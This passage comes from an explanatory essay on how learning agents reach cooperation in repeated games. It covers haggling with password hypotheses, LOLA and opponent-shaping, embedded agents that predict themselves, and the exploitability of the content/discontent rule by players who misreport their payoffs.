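The list always includes the hypothesis that anything may happen, which nothing can contradict.

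In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player begins with the hypothesis that the other will cooperate while they defect, because that would give them a payoff of 4. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail. The players then try hypotheses with slightly lower payoffs, such as that they can defect in nine rounds out of ten. These also fail, because the two players' payoffs cannot add up to more than 6. If both lower their demands at about the same rate, they should eventually demand about 3 each and cooperate.

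If the players lower their demands at different rates, their payoffs differ. If player 1 runs out of ambitious hypotheses slightly sooner, he may end up always cooperating while player 2 defects in one round out of five. Player 1 then gets 2.4 and player 2 gets 3.2, which is still Pareto-optimal. But if player 1's demands fall much faster, he may reach the hypothesis that anything may happen, under which defecting guarantees him 1. He has no reason to abandon this hypothesis, so mutual defection becomes the likely result. A player therefore gains by lowering his demands slowly, but not so slowly that the other player reaches this hypothesis.

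Players with compatible demands must also start to cooperate at the same time. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who tries stag while the other is trying something else will conclude that the other doesn't hunt stag. Password hypotheses address this problem. An example is the hypothesis that once a hunter has played the sequence stag, hare, hare, the other will hunt stag for as long as the first does. This hypothesis predicts nothing until the password is complete, so nothing can contradict it before then. The other hunter isn't waiting for a password, but if both hunters happen to complete their passwords at the same time, both hunt stag and both hypotheses come true.

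A game with two actions has about a million passwords of length 20. If each hunter finishes a password about once in 200 rounds, their two cycles have only about 40,000 combinations of positions, so the hunters should finish together long before they run out of passwords.

If a hypothesis on a player's list is true, his payoff is provably at least what that hypothesis predicts, in the limit as he comes to value later rounds as much as the present one. He tries a false hypothesis only if it predicts at least as high a payoff as the true one, and he gets about that payoff as long as he keeps returning to situations that the false hypothesis describes correctly. He may get less in the other rounds, but there are at most N(S + 1) of them, where N is the number of hypotheses and S is the largest number of states in any of them. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to 10 states, that is 11,000 rounds, which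 have little effect on the payoff of a patient enough player. The proof assumes that he can always return to a hypothesis's starting state, so it excludes opponents who never forgive. A second result covers all hypotheses of this kind by lengthening the list as the player becomes more patient.

By itself, the guarantee promises two hagglers very little. The only hypothesis that is sure to be true of the other is that anything may happen, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma this promises 1. Two conjectures go further:

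- If a game has a single Pareto-optimal outcome, players reach it with a probability that tends to one as their hypotheses become more complex. Password hypotheses must keep a fixed share of each prior, and the passwords must vary enough in length.
- In any two-player game, play ends either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or with one player getting only the payoff he can guarantee himself while the other plays a best response to him.

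The arguments for both are informal and cover only hypotheses without probabilities. With three players, haggling can fail. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each demand 1, 2 or 3. They all get what they demand if their demands are 3, 3 and 1, respectively, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both demand 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. In all other cases, everyone gets nothing. All three start at 3 and lower their demands together, so Alice and Bob stop at 2, although all three would be better off with 3, 3 and 1.

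Hagglers, unlike players who rely on a shared reflective oracle, can have different hypotheses and priors, and nobody has to choose a fixed point for them.

### Games without conflict

Reaching a good outcome is easier if the players agree on which one is best, as they do when they all always receive the same payoff. Xiaofeng Wang and Tuomas Sandholm's optimal adaptive learning (2002) is for such games, including those whose situation changes as the players act. The players estimate the payoff of every combination of actions. In each situation, they replace the game with a simplified one that gives a payoff of 1 to the combinations that currently look best and 0 to all others. They play this simplified game using a variant of Young's process, in which each player responds to a sample of recent actions.

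The simplification removes what keeps two hunters on hare when hunting hare also takes two people. In the real game, a hunter who switches from hare to stag alone loses 2, but in the simplified game mutual hare hunting has a payoff of 0, so he loses nothing by trying stag. Wang and Sandholm proved that the players converge to an optimal equilibrium with probability one. The players must see each other's actions and keep trying every combination of them, of which there are 1,024 with ten players and two actions each.

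Pareto Actor-Critic, which Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht introduced in 2022, trains neural networks for a wider class of games. The players' payoffs may differ, but one outcome must be best for everybody. Each player evaluates an action by assuming that the others will respond in the way that is best for that player. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is then worth 4 and hunting hare 3, so both players hunt stag. In tests, players trained with this method earned higher payoffs than those trained with seven other learning methods.

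The same optimistic assumption leads to bad outcomes when players' interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gives defection a value of 4 and cooperation a value of 3, so both players defect. In Chicken, it gives going straight a value of 4 and swerving a value of 3, so both drivers go straight and crash. Hagglers start with this assumption but drop it when it fails.

### Learning about the other's learning

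Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) in 2018 for games with conflict. An ordinary learner adjusts its rule as if the other player's rule will stay the same, whereas a LOLA learner predicts how the other player will adjust next and accounts for its own rule's influence on that adjustment.

Suppose two players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probability x after the other cooperates and y after he defects, and both start with x = y = 1/2. Neither responds to what the other does, so an ordinary learner gains by cooperating less, and he lowers x and y at equal rates of 0.5. A LOLA learner also takes into account that the other player would have more reason to cooperate if the learner responded more strongly to him. If he expects the other to take a learning step of size 0.2, he raises x at a rate of 0.4 and lowers y at a rate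 of 1.4. Both players therefore start to copy each other, and once x − y exceeds 1/3, cooperating more benefits each player even apart from its effect on the other's learning. If the expected step is smaller than 1/9, both x and y fall.

In Foerster's experiments, two LOLA learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned to play tit-for-tat, whereas ordinary learners defected. But a player who can steer an opponent's learning can also exploit that opponent. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues trained a player to influence an opponent's entire course of learning without needing to know how the opponent learns. The player learned to extort ordinary learners.

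*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods of this kind often assume that the other player doesn't use them. If both players use LOLA, each predicts the other's next step as if the other were an ordinary learner. A player that instead models the other as a LOLA learner makes the same kind of mistake if the other has also made this correction.

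### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues propose agents that learn to predict how other agents learn, instead of assuming it, and that also predict themselves. An ordinary Bayesian player has beliefs about its environment, including the other players, and treats its own action as separate from that environment. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies the agent's behaviour along with everyone else's. Its action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what the others will do.

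Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that the other player will match its action with probability m. It then expects 3m from cooperating and 4 − 3m from defecting, so it cooperates if m is above 2/3.

Meulemans and colleagues measure how similar an agent believes the players are by the information its own policy gives it about its environment. In this example, that is 1 bit for an exact copy, about half a bit when m is 0.9, and 0.08 bits when m is at the threshold of 2/3. They prove that if the policy gives no information, the agent behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian player.

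Their solution concept, the subjective embedded equilibrium, builds on Spohn's dependency equilibrium. It has two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, when it treats its actions as evidence.
- Nothing that happens in play contradicts those beliefs.

In the approximate version, each agent's predictions of play need only be within ε of the truth. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in an infinitely repeated game reach this equilibrium after a finite time for any ε above zero, provided they see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. The agents' beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, which here means giving positive probability to the actual universe, including the agents themselves. Finally, their beliefs must not completely rule out any course of play.

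This theorem doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality. Suppose an agent assigns 97 per cent probability to a universe in which both players defect, 2.5 per cent to one in which only it cooperates, and 0.5 per cent to one in which both cooperate. For the next round alone, it expects 0.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It defects, the other player defects, and it becomes more certain of its beliefs. If the two small probabilities were swapped, it would expect 2.5 from cooperating and would cooperate. Its choice depends on two universes it considers very unlikely, and if it defects, it never learns which of them better predicted the result of cooperating. The happy dancer, who evaluated his rule by excluding cases, had the same problem.

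Two agents may also cooperate forever because they wrongly believe they are copies of each other. Each believes that its own defection would be a sign that the other defects too, so neither defects and tests the belief. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also define an embedded equilibrium, in which alternatives are evaluated using the agents' actual similarities to each other. Agents converge to this stricter equilibrium only under further conditions.

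They give a reason to expect agents to hold beliefs that favour cooperation. Their universal agents give simpler universes a higher prior probability, and a universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe, because a program that both agents use only has to be described once. If the program takes 100 bits, two copies take little more than 100, while two unrelated programs of that length take 200. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment. But in the example above, the agent needs more than 0.08 bits of information before cooperating has the higher expected payoff, and its policy may carry less than that.

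The same prior helps with prediction. An agent's total prediction error over all time can't exceed the number of bits its prior assigns to the true universe, so believing in similarity can lower this limit from about 200 bits to about 100. The limit may be loose, but taking similarity into account never makes predictions worse on average over the agent's own prior.

Meulemans and colleagues construct an idealised predictor, the reflective universal inductor, to satisfy the grain of truth condition. Its hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. These theorems are about ideal agents, and the closest practical version plans only a few steps ahead and uses its prediction of its own behaviour for everything after that. As it learns to predict its own planning, it effectively plans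 further and further ahead.

Treating actions as evidence leads an agent to pay in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail example. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy argued that a learner that has partial hypotheses, as a haggler does, would learn to refuse if the situation kept recurring. One hypothesis is that a scandal has a 0.4 per cent chance whatever the learner does, which guarantees an average loss of at most $0.6 million if it never pays. Another is that paying prevents the scandal. Nothing the learner sees contradicts this second hypothesis, but it leaves open whether a blackmail message will arrive, so a scandal might always come without one. It therefore guarantees only that the loss won't exceed $150 million each time, and the learner prefers the first hypothesis because it has the better guarantee.

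### When one player uses a different rule

All these results assume that the players learn in compatible ways. Shah and Marden examined what happens when one player departs from the content/discontent rule. If he acts at random, everyone else stays discontent and every outcome occurs equally often. If he always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player learns to defect.

A self-interested player can do better by being pickier. Suppose each player becomes content with probability ε^(b(1−u)) instead of ε^(1−u), where each has his own value of b and a higher b makes him pickier. Shah and Marden prove that raising b gives a player's payoff proportionally more weight in the sum that the players end up maximising. Their Prisoner's Dilemma matches the one used here, except that mutual cooperation gives each player 2.5 instead of 3. In their game, if one player doubles his b, the outcome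 changes from mutual cooperation to one where he defects and the other cooperates. In the game used here, he has to more than triple it.

The theorem doesn't allow b to exceed 1, so nobody can gain this way if everyone already sets b to 1. But Shah and Marden give another rule that exploits even these players. A player using it becomes discontent fairly often unless he is getting his highest possible payoff, so only outcomes that give him that payoff last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

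They also prove that no better design can fix this. If a rule depends only on a player's own actions and payoffs, and leads to the highest sum whenever everyone uses it, a player can follow it exactly but feed it false payoffs. Suppose player 1 enters 4.5 when he gets 4, but only 0.1 when he gets 3 and 0.05 when he gets 1. Player 2 can't see this, so play goes exactly as it would if these were player 1's real payoffs. Lone defection by player 1 now has the highest sum, 4.5 compared with 3.1 for mutual cooperation, so the rule leads there and player 1 gets 4.

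If both players enter false payoffs in this way, the two lopsided outcomes have the highest sum. Over the long run each player gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2. The choice between true and false payoffs is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Player 1 / player 2 | True payoffs | False payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| False payoffs | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

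### Cooperating with copies

This fragility bears on Demski's suggestion, in a comment on Finnveden's post, that we could at least require an algorithm to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes with copies of itself. Demski offered the content/discontent rule as evidence that learning can do this, but conceded that the rule is slow and exploitable. The rule also needs deterministic payoffs and a definite history of play, whereas a player who reasons about similar situations may never have been in the present one. Cooperative oracles don't need a history, but they don't involve learning.

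Kosoy wanted to solve the grain of truth problem first. Kosoy thought Pareto-optimal outcomes might still be overwhelmingly likely in repeated games, or between players who can read each other's code, perhaps because these outcomes have the largest basins of attraction. Kosoy also asked how similar the copies must be to cooperate, what disadvantages such cooperation has elsewhere, and whether it is essential to being rational.

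Shah and Marden's results answer much of this for the content/discontent rule. Players can experiment at different rates, since c has no effect on where they end up. They can also differ in pickiness, and with the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation survives unless one is more than three times as picky as the other. But they must all enter their true payoffs, and each would gain by entering false ones. This is a considerable drawback, and it supports Kosoy's doubt that rationality alone requires such a rule.

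Demski had also pointed out that some strategies for repeated games reach Pareto-optimal outcomes with a fairly broad class of other strategies and are still very hard to exploit. Shah and Marden's theorem doesn't rule these out, because it covers only players who see nothing but their own actions and payoffs. A player who sees the other defect can defect in return. But as *Pavlov Generalizes* points out, he has to know what counts as defection in that game. He must work out who the other players are and what they want, and share with them some idea of what cooperation would be.
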